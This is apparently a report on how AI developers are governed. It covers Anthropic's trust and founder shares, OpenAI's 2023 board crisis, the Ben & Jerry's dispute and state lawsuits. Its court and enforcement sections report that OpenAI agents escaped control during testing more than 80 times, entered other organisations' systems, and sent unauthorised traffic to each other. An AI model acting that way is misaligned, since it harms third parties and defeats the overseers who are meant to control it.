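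The founders probably can't abolish the Trust's powers through an ordinary charter amendment. The board would have to approve the amendment first, and the Trust elects most of the board. Delaware's default rules would also give the Trust a separate vote on any amendment that harmed Class T. A special override would avoid both obstacles, so its exact terms matter more than the founders' 50.1%.

The override also affects whether the Trust's directors would dare to dismiss Dario Amodei. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, Anthropic's investors and clients asked whether the same thing could happen there. Brian Israel, the company's general counsel, told them it couldn't, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. At the time, the Trust couldn't yet elect a majority of Anthropic's board. With all four seats now filled, its directors have enough votes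 to dismiss Amodei. But his co-founders and employees are the people most likely to object. They could threaten to leave, and if thezvi is right, they also have a legal way to overrule the Trust.

### After the founders leave

The Class F share lapses after most of the founders have gone. Class A shareholders will then decide general votes, including the election of the three directors the Trust doesn't choose. The employees' Class E shares will also expire, so the founders and employees will no longer be able to use these special shares against the Trust. thezvi expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on.

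At that point Anthropic's board will divide into three groups of similar size, whose members will serve staggered three-year terms. If each group contains one of the three seats that Class A shareholders elect, investors will need three annual elections to replace all three directors, who will still hold only three of the seven seats. Large American companies, by contrast, have mostly moved towards electing every director each year this century.

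A staggered board could also weaken the Trust. By default, Delaware law requires cause to remove directors from such a board. If that rule applied to the Trust's directors, the Trust might have to wait up to three years to replace one who had approved a reckless release, so the charter needs to preserve the Trust's right to remove directors without cause.

Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the Class T share disappears or passes to someone with no commitment to its mission. It says in its prospectus that it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", The Standard reports. If either happened, directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose.

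The listing has made it much easier for shareholders to sue over how directors balance that purpose against profit. For a listed company, Delaware requires the plaintiffs to own either 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, 2% would be worth $30 billion, so the $2 million threshold applies.

### The argument over founder control

Before the listing, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders would have extra votes for the first time, to help insulate them from outside shareholders. In the prospectus, Anthropic calls its founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It also warns investors that pursuing that mission could lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities.

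Anthropic had a practical reason to create the Class F share before selling shares to the public. Without it, investors might have won the three seats that the Trust doesn't control, and might eventually have assembled a large enough majority to override the Trust. The founders' votes now prevent this. The seven founders hold those votes equally, so the chief executive has less personal power than he would if he held them all.

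Critics object that the founders have protected themselves as well as the mission. Popular AI argues that the structure could shield long-term research from demands for quick returns but also concentrates authority in a few people whose views on safety and acceptable uses may shape Anthropic's models for years. Anthropic acknowledges that the interests of the Trust, Founder LLC and individual founders may differ from those of other shareholders.

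The founders' control helps the public when they are more cautious than investors, but not when they are wrong about a model's safety. In that case, the Trust's directors are the main check on them inside the company. If the founders could overrule the Trust with the support of employees who trust their judgment, that check might fail when it was most needed. Anthropic could reduce this risk by also requiring an independent body's consent, or by delaying any override by several months.

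Even without shareholder pressure, Anthropic still faces competition. thezvi reads the prospectus as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone, although the company has agreed to host outside evaluators. He adds that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use its models to build better ones. Founders who believe this may reject a long pause even if no investor can dismiss them.

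## Case histories: boards that overrode investors

In November 2023 the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman, its chief executive, without consulting investors, and reinstated him five days later. In July 2021 the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in the occupied Palestinian territories, a decision its independent directors had made over the objections of its owner, Unilever. A year later Unilever arranged for the sales to continue indefinitely. Investors could not vote out either group of directors.

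### OpenAI, November 2023

The nonprofit controlled a for-profit subsidiary that ran the business. Three of the nonprofit's six board members worked at OpenAI: Altman, board chair Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive; and Tasha McCauley, a management scientist at the RAND Corporation.

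On paper, the power of OpenAI's nonprofit board was almost complete. Fried and Reiter note that only the directors could elect or remove other directors, and that they seem to have had no obligation except to the nonprofit's mission. Microsoft owned 49% of the subsidiary and had committed up to $13 billion, but it had no say in who sat on the board. OpenAI had told every investor that it would be wise to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation".

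At noon on Friday 17 November, the directors other than Brockman told Altman on a video call that he was losing his job and his board seat. Altman later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he warned them that announcing this in a blog post would cause chaos, calling it "a terrible way to execute it" (Lopatto, 2026). The directors replied that it was too late to stop. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Microsoft had only a few minutes' warning. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, and Brockman resigned in protest.

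Over the weekend, Microsoft, Thrive Capital and other investors pressed for Altman's return, and OpenAI's senior managers negotiated with the board. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company collapse. One director replied that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission".

On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch. The four remaining directors told staff in a memo that dismissing Altman was "the only path to advance and defend the mission". Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman, together with colleagues, would join the company to lead a new AI research team.

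On Monday 20 November, 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati signed it, as did Sutskever, who publicly regretted his part in the dismissal.

The board gave in on Wednesday. D'Angelo kept his seat, the other directors stepped down, and two new directors joined him. Altman returned as chief executive immediately and rejoined the board in March 2024. Microsoft gained the right to send a non-voting observer to board meetings but had given up that right by October 2024, according to McDonnell and Rozenshtein. Sutskever and Murati eventually left to start competing companies.

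### What the directors knew

Toner testified in 2026 that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. She said this was typical of how little management told the directors.

The directors' evidence against Altman came largely from his own executives. Toner said that Sutskever approached her with serious concerns, and that the board acted on a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candour rather than any single act (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying", according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever* (2025) confirms that he sent a 52-page memo to the independent directors, not the whole board. Murati testified that Altman told different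 people opposite things (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

Altman disputes this account. He told the court that there had been "misunderstandings" and that "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the trial did not settle who was right.

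OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Sam Altman's dismissal, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to worries about product safety or the pace of development. It also criticised the directors for acting quickly, without a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns. OpenAI never published the full report, so readers can't check these conclusions.

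Fried and Reiter, by contrast, say safety was apparently at least part of the motive. The two accounts may be closer than they look, because directors who distrust their chief executive can't rely on what he tells them about safety. In its announcement, the board similarly said that Altman's lack of candour had hindered its work.

The episode shows how much a board without its own investigators depends on insiders. Sutskever had a board seat and could speak to the other directors as an equal. An employee with the same evidence but no seat would have risked more by coming forward.

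### Why the board could not enforce its decision

On Sunday 19 November, the board still had enough practical power to replace one interim chief executive with another. By the end of Monday it had lost that power, although its legal powers had not changed. Even after Sutskever changed sides, the three other directors could have outvoted him and kept Altman out, but OpenAI would probably have lost most of its staff to Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority over them. Destroying OpenAI might have served the mission if it had stopped dangerous work, but the work would have continued elsewhere.

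Poor information explains part of the failure. WilmerHale found that the directors hadn't expected to destabilise the company, so they misjudged how employees and investors would react. Employees had little idea why the board acted. A fuller explanation might have won some of them over, but it probably wouldn't have been enough, because Sutskever and Murati knew the case against Altman unusually well and still signed the letter.

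Employees also had money at stake. Many owned part of OpenAI, and Bloomberg had reported in October 2023 that the company was negotiating a sale of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. A collapse would have put that sale at risk. In 2026, when OpenAI was valued at $852 billion, Sutskever estimated his stake at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News. The same fraction would have been worth about $700 million in November 2023. But he had turned down a salary of $6 million a year at Google to join OpenAI, so money was probably not his only motive.

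Employees' shares gave them a reason to want OpenAI to survive, but also made their threat to leave harder to believe, because a mass departure would have wrecked the shares' value. Microsoft's offer to hire them made the threat credible, because they could move together and keep working for Altman. Without that offer, 700 people would have had to look for jobs separately, and the board could have waited for some to change their minds.

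The timing is consistent with this explanation. The directors held out against investors and managers all weekend and gave way only after the offer and the letter. But the two came within about a day of each other, so nobody can tell how many employees would have signed the letter without Microsoft's offer.

The remedy depends on which explanation matters most. A board that lacks information can hire investigators, hear the chief executive's answer and prepare its reasons before it acts. If employees fear for their wealth, the board needs a successor who can reassure them that the company will survive. A rival's offer is harder to counter, especially if the rival has looser safety rules.

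### Ben & Jerry's, 2000 to 2026

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and tried to run it for social causes as well as profit. By 1999 its shares had fallen nearly 50% from their peak. Unilever, a large consumer goods company, bought it in 2000 and agreed to an unusual division of power, which Fried and Reiter describe using the merger documents.

Unilever filled two of the new board's eleven seats. Independent directors held the other nine. They elected their own successors, and only a majority of them could remove an independent director. The board had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. It could block any licence or other use of the trademark that it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand's integrity. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled the company's finances and operations.

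For two decades the two sides kept their disputes private. The independent directors later said in a lawsuit that Unilever had dropped a plan to close a Vermont factory in 2008 after they objected. If so, the arrangement sometimes worked, but out of public view.

Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had held a licence since the late 1980s to make and sell Ben & Jerry's ice cream in Israel and in territory beyond its 1967 borders. In July 2020 Ben & Jerry's board told management to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements. This was difficult because Israeli law forbids companies to discriminate between customers by location. On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022.

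The announcement also promised that the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive, a Unilever appointee, had added that promise against the board's wishes. The directors complained to NBC, but the staff who ran the website reported to the chief executive.

Unilever then faced boycotts and lawsuits, and at least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell its securities. Its shares lost almost $10 billion within days. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) puts the fall over the following months at $20 billion to $26 billion. Both figures probably overstate the harm from the dispute, because Unilever published disappointing results the same week as the announcement. Its chief executive later announced his retirement, but he had also faced criticism over a failed attempt to buy part of the drug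 company GSK.

In June 2022 Unilever settled Zinger's lawsuit by giving him the rights to permanently sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories. The independent directors sued Unilever the next month. In a settlement that December, Unilever agreed to give $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups and to buy almonds from a Palestinian collective. It later committed $2 million a year to the almond purchases, or to the farmers' direct benefit, for at least ten years. The directors sued again in November 2024, claiming that Unilever had broken the agreement and blocked their public statements, which Unilever denied.

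Unilever separated its ice cream business into the Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025. Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, counting time already served, which disqualified the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. It also required directors to sign its code of conduct. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign, which left only the two directors appointed by the parent company. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge these changes.

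### The argument for letting investors dismiss guardians

Fried and Reiter describe these cases as "double trouble", in which mission guardians harm investors and also achieve the opposite of what they wanted. Ben & Jerry's directors wanted to end sales in the territories, but Zinger ended up with a permanent right to sell there. OpenAI's directors, as Fried and Reiter read the case, thought Altman was unsafe, but he stayed while most of the directors and several safety-minded researchers left.

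Their explanation is that nobody can reward guardians for doing their job well. A company can link a manager's pay to profit, but it has no comparable measure of benefit to humanity. If investors can't dismiss the guardians either, they become "agents without principals", who may misjudge their own power or care more about taking a stand than about the result.

Fried and Reiter favour giving a large majority of investors the power to dismiss guardians, which they call a "kill switch". They expect the threat of dismissal to restrain guardians without investors having to act on it. Fried told Gioino that guardians could then push a company in a certain direction but "can't go too far". Anthropic's original design included a kill switch, although its 2026 listing changed who can overrule its trust.

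Fried and Reiter doubt that investors would use the switch if humanity were really in danger. They argue that most investors would share the guardians' fear, and that the rest might worry about public criticism or government intervention. But they accept that the switch still weakens guardians and so makes them more likely to do too little. Fried was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration related to one of the disputes in the paper.

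### How strong the evidence is

Fried and Reiter count only three companies that have combined investors with guardians whose mission could seriously conflict with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They exclude Patagonia, Bosch and Mozilla because these have no outside investors, and Hershey and Novo Nordisk because the trust and foundation that control them depend on the companies' profits. These exclusions are reasonable but leave very little evidence. Investors lacked a kill switch at two of the three companies, and both companies ran into serious trouble.

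Two failures out of two is inconclusive, since it would happen about 5% of the time even if only 22% of such companies ever failed (0.22 × 0.22 ≈ 0.05). Ben & Jerry's went about 21 years before its failure and OpenAI's 2019 structure nearly five, which makes two failures in about 26 company-years. If both companies faced the same constant risk, a 95% confidence interval for the average time to failure would run from about five years to more than a hundred. Even this range understates the uncertainty, because an ice cream maker and an AI developer hardly face the same risk.

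If the Ben & Jerry's directors had done nothing, Zinger would probably have gone on selling under his licence, as he had for three decades. By acting, they lost the chance to refuse him a renewal later, but they probably didn't cause sales that would otherwise have stopped. They also obtained money for Palestinian farmers, which they might count as a partial success.

Fried and Reiter argue that the dispute lay outside the company's historical mission, which had focused on issues such as sustainability and farming. But the company's articles also committed it to "eliminate injustices in our local, national and international communities". This gave the directors some basis for their view, although the articles described the mission as nonpartisan.

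Sutskever might have left OpenAI even if the directors had not dismissed Sam Altman, because he had spent a year collecting evidence against him. Murati had serious complaints about Altman too, so their departures are weak evidence that the directors made OpenAI less safe. If WilmerHale was right that the directors were not acting on safety concerns, the episode is better evidence of a badly managed dismissal than of directors taking their mission too far. Fried and Reiter concede that the directors may have had other motives, but still doubt that directors accountable to investors would have let either crisis happen.

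Such directors would probably have consulted Microsoft before dismissing Altman. That could have prevented the crisis, but it might also have meant keeping a chief executive they didn't trust.

Giving investors the power to dismiss guardians also discourages good decisions. In the earlier example of a dangerous release worth $10 billion, shareholders who cared only about money would want to dismiss a guardian who blocked it, even though blocking it would leave society as a whole better off. Fried and Reiter suggest that investors may object less when a danger is obvious, but the danger is often in dispute before a release. Guardians who expect investors to doubt them may give in without anyone learning that they had wanted to oppose the release.

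### Guardians who do too little

Most critics of these arrangements expect guardians to be too weak. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor whom Fried and Reiter cite, wrote in 2023 that even creative structures would "struggle to tame the profit motive", because AI developers need so much money from investors. A 2025 note in the *Harvard Law Review* argued that employees paid in shares care more about profit than about the mission, and that a drift towards profit may be inevitable. The OpenAI employees' letter fits this prediction, although their motives were probably mixed.

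OpenAI's history after November 2023 supports these critics. McDonnell and Rozenshtein wrote in October 2024 that the company had come to look like an ordinary Silicon Valley business, and that many insiders thought it was neglecting its safety commitments. Two months later OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control, but it dropped that plan after two attorneys general became involved. Fried doesn't expect the current directors to take drastic action soon. He also told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure got in the way of a stock market listing, the company might ask the attorneys general to change the terms they agreed in 2025.

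Zico Kolter's committee requested two delays, which is some evidence that the overseers who came after 2023 have not been entirely passive.

A board whose only strong power is to dismiss the chief executive may tolerate problems for a long time and then act drastically. Smaller powers, such as ordering an investigation or delaying a release, let directors respond earlier and with less disruption. They also let employees and investors get used to the board saying no.

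McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggest that employees, or organisations working on AI safety, could appoint some directors. OpenAI's employees threatened to walk out over Altman's firing in November 2023, so it seems unlikely that directors they had chosen would have stood up to him. Directors chosen by a safety organisation might have, but they would have faced the same threat. McDonnell and Rozenshtein also warn that unusual corporate structures could give regulators a false sense of security.

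### What removal rights were worth

The two boards had quite different powers:

| Power | OpenAI's nonprofit board, 2023 | Ben & Jerry's independent directors, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing their own successors | Yes | Yes |
| Dismissing the chief executive | Yes | No, Unilever appointed the chief executive |
| Controlling money and staff | Yes, on paper | No |
| Blocking decisions | Yes | Only on the mission and the brand |
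| Protection from removal by investors | No investor vote | No owner vote; in 2025 Magnum changed the bylaws, which the directors dispute |

At Ben & Jerry's, Unilever's right to appoint the chief executive proved more useful than the directors' right to guard the mission. Appointing the chief executive let Unilever alter the 2021 announcement, and controlling the business let it make the transfer Zinger wanted. The directors could sue, but by then the transfer had taken place. OpenAI's directors had the right to dismiss the chief executive, but they couldn't run the company without its staff.

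Neither board's protection from removal lasted. Employees and investors forced out most of OpenAI's directors, though they had no legal right to dismiss them, and Magnum forced out Ben & Jerry's independent directors by changing the rules. Fried and Reiter are right that investors cannot vote such directors out, but in calling them fully insulated they underestimate the pressure that others can apply.

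This gives some support to a formal kill switch. If removing guardians required a large majority of investors and a waiting period, the guardians would at least have time to explain themselves, which OpenAI's directors hardly had once the employees' letter appeared. But investors might use the new removal right as well as informal pressure.

Two cases aren't enough to establish how high such a majority should be, or how many good decisions the threat of dismissal would prevent. They are also weak evidence of how a dispute over a dangerous model would end. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive for a lack of candour, and Ben & Jerry's directors took a side in a political conflict. Neither board showed its staff test results and asked them to accept a delayed release. OpenAI's employees might have supported such a delay much more readily than Altman's dismissal.

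## Court cases and public enforcement

A developer's internal overseers may fail to act because they lack information, fear the disruption or agree with management. Someone outside the company would then have to sue, and the law gives few people the right to do so. Who can sue depends on whether the complaint concerns a charity's assets, directors' duties to shareholders or an injury to the person suing.

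### Who can sue over a charity

A charity's beneficiaries, unlike those of an ordinary trust, are usually too numerous and vaguely defined to sue. The beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit include everyone alive. If each of them could sue, the charity might spend much of its money on lawyers. American law therefore leaves enforcement mainly to state attorneys general, who represent the public. Most outsiders, including most donors, lack standing, the right to bring a case.

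California's nonprofit law makes exceptions for a charity's directors and officers, who may sue over a breach of charitable trust, and for relators, whom the attorney general authorises to bring a case. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), the California Supreme Court let a minority of a college's trustees sue the majority, who wanted the college to stop teaching osteopathy. The court reasoned that the attorney general might not hear of wrongdoing or understand its effects. A dissenting director of the OpenAI Foundation could make the same argument, but the Foundation is a Delaware corporation, so a court would first have to decide which state's rule applied.

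Everyone else can only ask the attorney general to act. In April 2025 more than 50 organisations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to investigate OpenAI's planned restructuring (Los Angeles Times' *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI's for-profit transition* (2025)). In May 2026, after he had accepted a revised plan, a coalition of similar size asked him to reopen the deal (Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026)), but he was not obliged to act on either request.

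American charity law also gives attorneys general few rules to enforce against investors. *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* compares it with European and British law and finds that many American nonprofits may control a business with few safeguards against outside investors' influence. The article recommends that reformers focus less on a nonprofit's independence from its founders and donors and more on its independence from the business's investors.

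### How two attorneys general changed OpenAI's plan

Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024) pointed out that Delaware had a reputation for leaving companies and nonprofits alone when its attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began asking about OpenAI's restructuring. But OpenAI was in a hurry because SoftBank, which led a $40 billion funding round in early 2025, could reduce its investment if OpenAI did not change its structure by the end of that year. A lawsuit that lasted into 2026 could have cost OpenAI billions even if the state eventually lost.

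The two offices used this position to raise issues beyond the price of the nonprofit's assets. In September 2025 they met OpenAI's lawyers in Wilmington and then sent the company a letter about ChatGPT's safety, especially for children, according to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*. The conditions they obtained that October included the Foundation's power to halt releases. In the announcement reproduced in WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*, Jennings's office credits "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general for OpenAI's decision to keep the nonprofit in control. OpenAI's chairman had also given them some of the credit, so they almost certainly influenced the outcome.

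Much of this bargaining power disappeared when the restructuring closed, because OpenAI no longer needed Bonta's approval for a deal with a deadline. CalMatters reported that he promised to keep "a close eye on OpenAI". The company would need his cooperation again if it asked to change the terms before a stock market listing, which Jesse Fried told Gioino it might do.

The attorneys general can still sue the Foundation's directors for breach of charitable trust. A court could order the directors to follow the mission, return misused assets or, in serious cases, give up their seats. California can also sue to enforce its signed agreement. The state's Government Code gives the attorney general ten years to bring a charitable trust claim. But a court might hesitate to undo a restructuring that the state accepted, especially after new investors have bought shares.

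### State action since the Hugging Face attack

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 led the attorneys general of California and Delaware to scrutinize OpenAI again. Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and then subpoenaed documents (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Delaware's Department of Justice served its own subpoena about a year after approving OpenAI's restructuring (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

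On 16 November Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, which made the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims: that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about safety and letting its agents enter other people's systems, and that its testing is a public nuisance because the potential harm to the community outweighs the social value of testing unsafely.

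Neither claim depends on OpenAI's origins as a charity, so Bonta could bring similar claims against a developer that had always been a business. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singles out one company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

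The fines may be too small to matter. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for a company worth $852 billion. The court could count many more, for example one for each misled customer, but fining one defendant $1 billion would require 400,000 violations.

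An injunction could do more. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from unlawful ones. A company that disobeys an injunction risks punishment for contempt of court. The Foundation, which oversees OpenAI, is also a defendant, so the judge could in principle issue orders to it as well. But any money the Foundation lost would come from the charitable assets that Bonta is supposed to protect.

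The case also shows how hard it is for a state to get information. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI replies that it has published a technical report and an independent report, notified the affected organisations and cooperated with the attorney general. If California is right, then four months after the attack it still didn't have the facts it wanted, despite its subpoenas and the quarterly meetings it secured in 2025.

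Other states have used ordinary consumer and injury law. In June 2026, Florida sued five OpenAI companies and Altman personally, seeking up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026)). Suing Altman matters because a fine paid by a company can cost the person who made the decision nothing. Florida's attorney general later asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

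In August, 15 attorneys general sent OpenAI a letter with a narrower request, asking it to stop only internal tests that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking, until it could show that it had them under control. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* reports that they also asked it not to punish whistleblowers. Alabama joined that letter, according to the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026), and later that month issued a subpoena demanding the names of everyone at OpenAI who had raised a safety concern. Investigators could use the names to find good witnesses, but employees who expect a state to collect their names may keep quiet, which would leave the company's own overseers less informed too.

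### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years. He claimed that OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves by building a for-profit business, and that Microsoft had helped them. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that he asked the court to return more than $130 billion to the nonprofit, remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and undo the restructuring. In effect, he wanted a judge to use removal powers that the nonprofit's board had chosen not to use.

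Time limits decided the case. Musk had three years to sue over a breach of charitable trust and two years for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. He filed the federal case in August 2024 and added Microsoft as a defendant that November. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the resulting cut-off dates as August 2021 for the charitable trust claim, August 2022 for unjust enrichment and November 2021 for the claim against Microsoft.

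Musk argued that he didn't understand the full extent of OpenAI's change until 2023. On 18 May 2026, after about 90 minutes of deliberation, a nine-person jury unanimously found that he had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it, saying that substantial evidence supported it, and dismissed the claims. She didn't decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. His company xAI has taken a separate trade secrets case against OpenAI to the same court.

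Short deadlines for filing suit work better for disputes over a single event than for disputes over gradual change. OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and proposed to end the nonprofit's control in 2024. A donor who sued at the first step might have had too little evidence of harm, while one who waited for a clearer pattern could lose the right to sue over the early steps. California's attorney general has more time to sue, and the finding that Musk sued too late doesn't bind the state, which wasn't a party to his case.

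Two law professors, Daniel Hemel and John Coates, testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit subsidiary, which had created great value for the nonprofit (CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). Their testimony is a good answer to the charge that someone stole the charity's money, but a weaker one to the worry that the nonprofit lost its practical power over the business, because a foundation can grow rich while its influence declines.

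The trial made OpenAI explain itself. Its leaders testified under oath, and the evidence included private emails, texts and Brockman's diaries. The trial also produced Zico Kolter's account of the two delays his committee had requested. A lawsuit can produce information and explanation even when the court imposes no consequences, but this one happened only because a billionaire with a rival company was willing to pay for it.

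### Shareholders of a public benefit corporation

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have a duty to balance profit against other interests. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty. Nobody can sue Anthropic for breaking a charitable trust, because it was never a charity.

Section 367 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires plaintiffs to meet the ownership threshold on the day they sue, but lets them combine their holdings. Anthropic's listing cut that threshold from 2% of its shares, worth $30 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, to $2 million worth. That is about 24,100 shares at the offer price of $83, so a hundred shareholders with $20,000 of stock each could sue together. OpenAI hasn't listed its shares, so its shareholders would need 2%, or about $17 billion worth at a valuation of $852 billion.

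Shareholders of an ordinary Delaware company need no minimum stake to sue on its behalf, as Open Casebook notes. Small shareholders therefore find it harder to sue a company over a promise to serve the public than to sue an ordinary company over its directors' usual duties. The older text of the law, in the Delaware Code's *§ 367 Derivative suits* (2019), mentioned only suits on the company's behalf, which left some room for small shareholders to sue in their own names. The current version applies the threshold to every type of suit, and Practical Law's *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)* (2020) already describes it that way.

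Shareholders who meet the threshold still face a demanding test. Directors satisfy their balancing duty if their decision is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict of interest who fails to strike the balance has not acted in bad faith or disloyally. This makes damages hard to win, because Delaware charters commonly protect directors from paying them for mere carelessness. A shareholder would have a better chance against a board that had approved a release without reading the safety results.

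The same right could also help investors who want fewer safeguards. Shareholders' profits are one of the three interests the board must balance, so someone with $2 million in Anthropic shares could sue if the board delayed a profitable release. The lenient test would protect a cautious board from that suit, but it would also protect a reckless board from a suit over too few safeguards.

An older kind of suit may work better against directors who ignore safety altogether. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a shareholder of the ice cream maker Blue Bell sued its directors after contaminated products killed three people. He had inspected the board's records and found no sign that the directors regularly discussed food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor a risk so central to the business. Such a claim enforces the ordinary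 duty of loyalty, so the 2% threshold probably doesn't apply. Any damages would go to the company, though, and a board that reviewed safety regularly but judged it badly would probably win.

### How the 2025 amendments narrowed inspection

The Blue Bell case depended on the shareholder's access to records. Before 2025, Delaware's statute did not define the "books and records" a shareholder could inspect, so judges decided how many records each shareholder's purpose required. In *KT4 Partners v. Palantir* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder obtain emails because Palantir had handled the matter informally and its formal documents would not have shown what happened.

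The 2025 amendments replaced this flexible approach with a fixed list of mostly formal documents. A shareholder must describe their purpose and the records they want "with reasonable particularity", and the records must relate specifically to that purpose. The company may restrict how the shareholder uses the records, so the public may learn nothing from a successful inspection. If the company never kept minutes or certain other formal records, a court can order it to produce an equivalent.

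A shareholder could still obtain the minutes that mattered at Blue Bell. A case built on staff messages would be harder to start, because those are not on the list. For example, the engineers who saw unauthorised traffic between OpenAI's agents in May 2026 may have discussed it only among themselves. If nobody told the directors, the minutes would show only that the board hadn't discussed it. That might help prove poor monitoring, but a shareholder would first need some other reason to suspect a problem.

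A public benefit corporation must send its shareholders a report on its public benefit at least every two years. The board chooses the standards for measuring progress. The law doesn't require the company to publish the report or have an outsider certify it, although a charter can require both. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit tax specialist, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when it has to publish so little.

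### People who own no shares

People harmed by an AI developer have none of these shareholder rights, and Delaware's statute explicitly provides that a public benefit corporation's public benefit purpose does not give its directors a duty to them. They can sue for an ordinary injury, as Hugging Face could over the break-in, but usually only if they have already been harmed or can show that harm is imminent.

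In November 2026, the American consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, asking a court to halt further AI development and arguing that the companies cannot adequately control their systems, according to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности* (2026). Courts generally want plaintiffs to show an injury of their own, which is hard to do when everyone shares the risk. An attorney general who sues over a public nuisance avoids this difficulty, because protecting the community is part of the job.

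### The state as a holder of control rights

A government could also acquire rights inside a developer and use them before any harm occurs. In 2025 the US government took such rights in two industrial companies. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel that June, the government made its approval conditional on a *golden share*, a single share with special vetoes. Two months later the government agreed to buy 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants it had awarded but not yet paid.

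| | US Steel golden share | Intel stake |
|---|---|---|
| Claim on profits | None | 9.9% of the shares, plus a warrant for up to another 5% if Intel gives up majority control of its chip factories business |
| Directors | Government appoints one | None |
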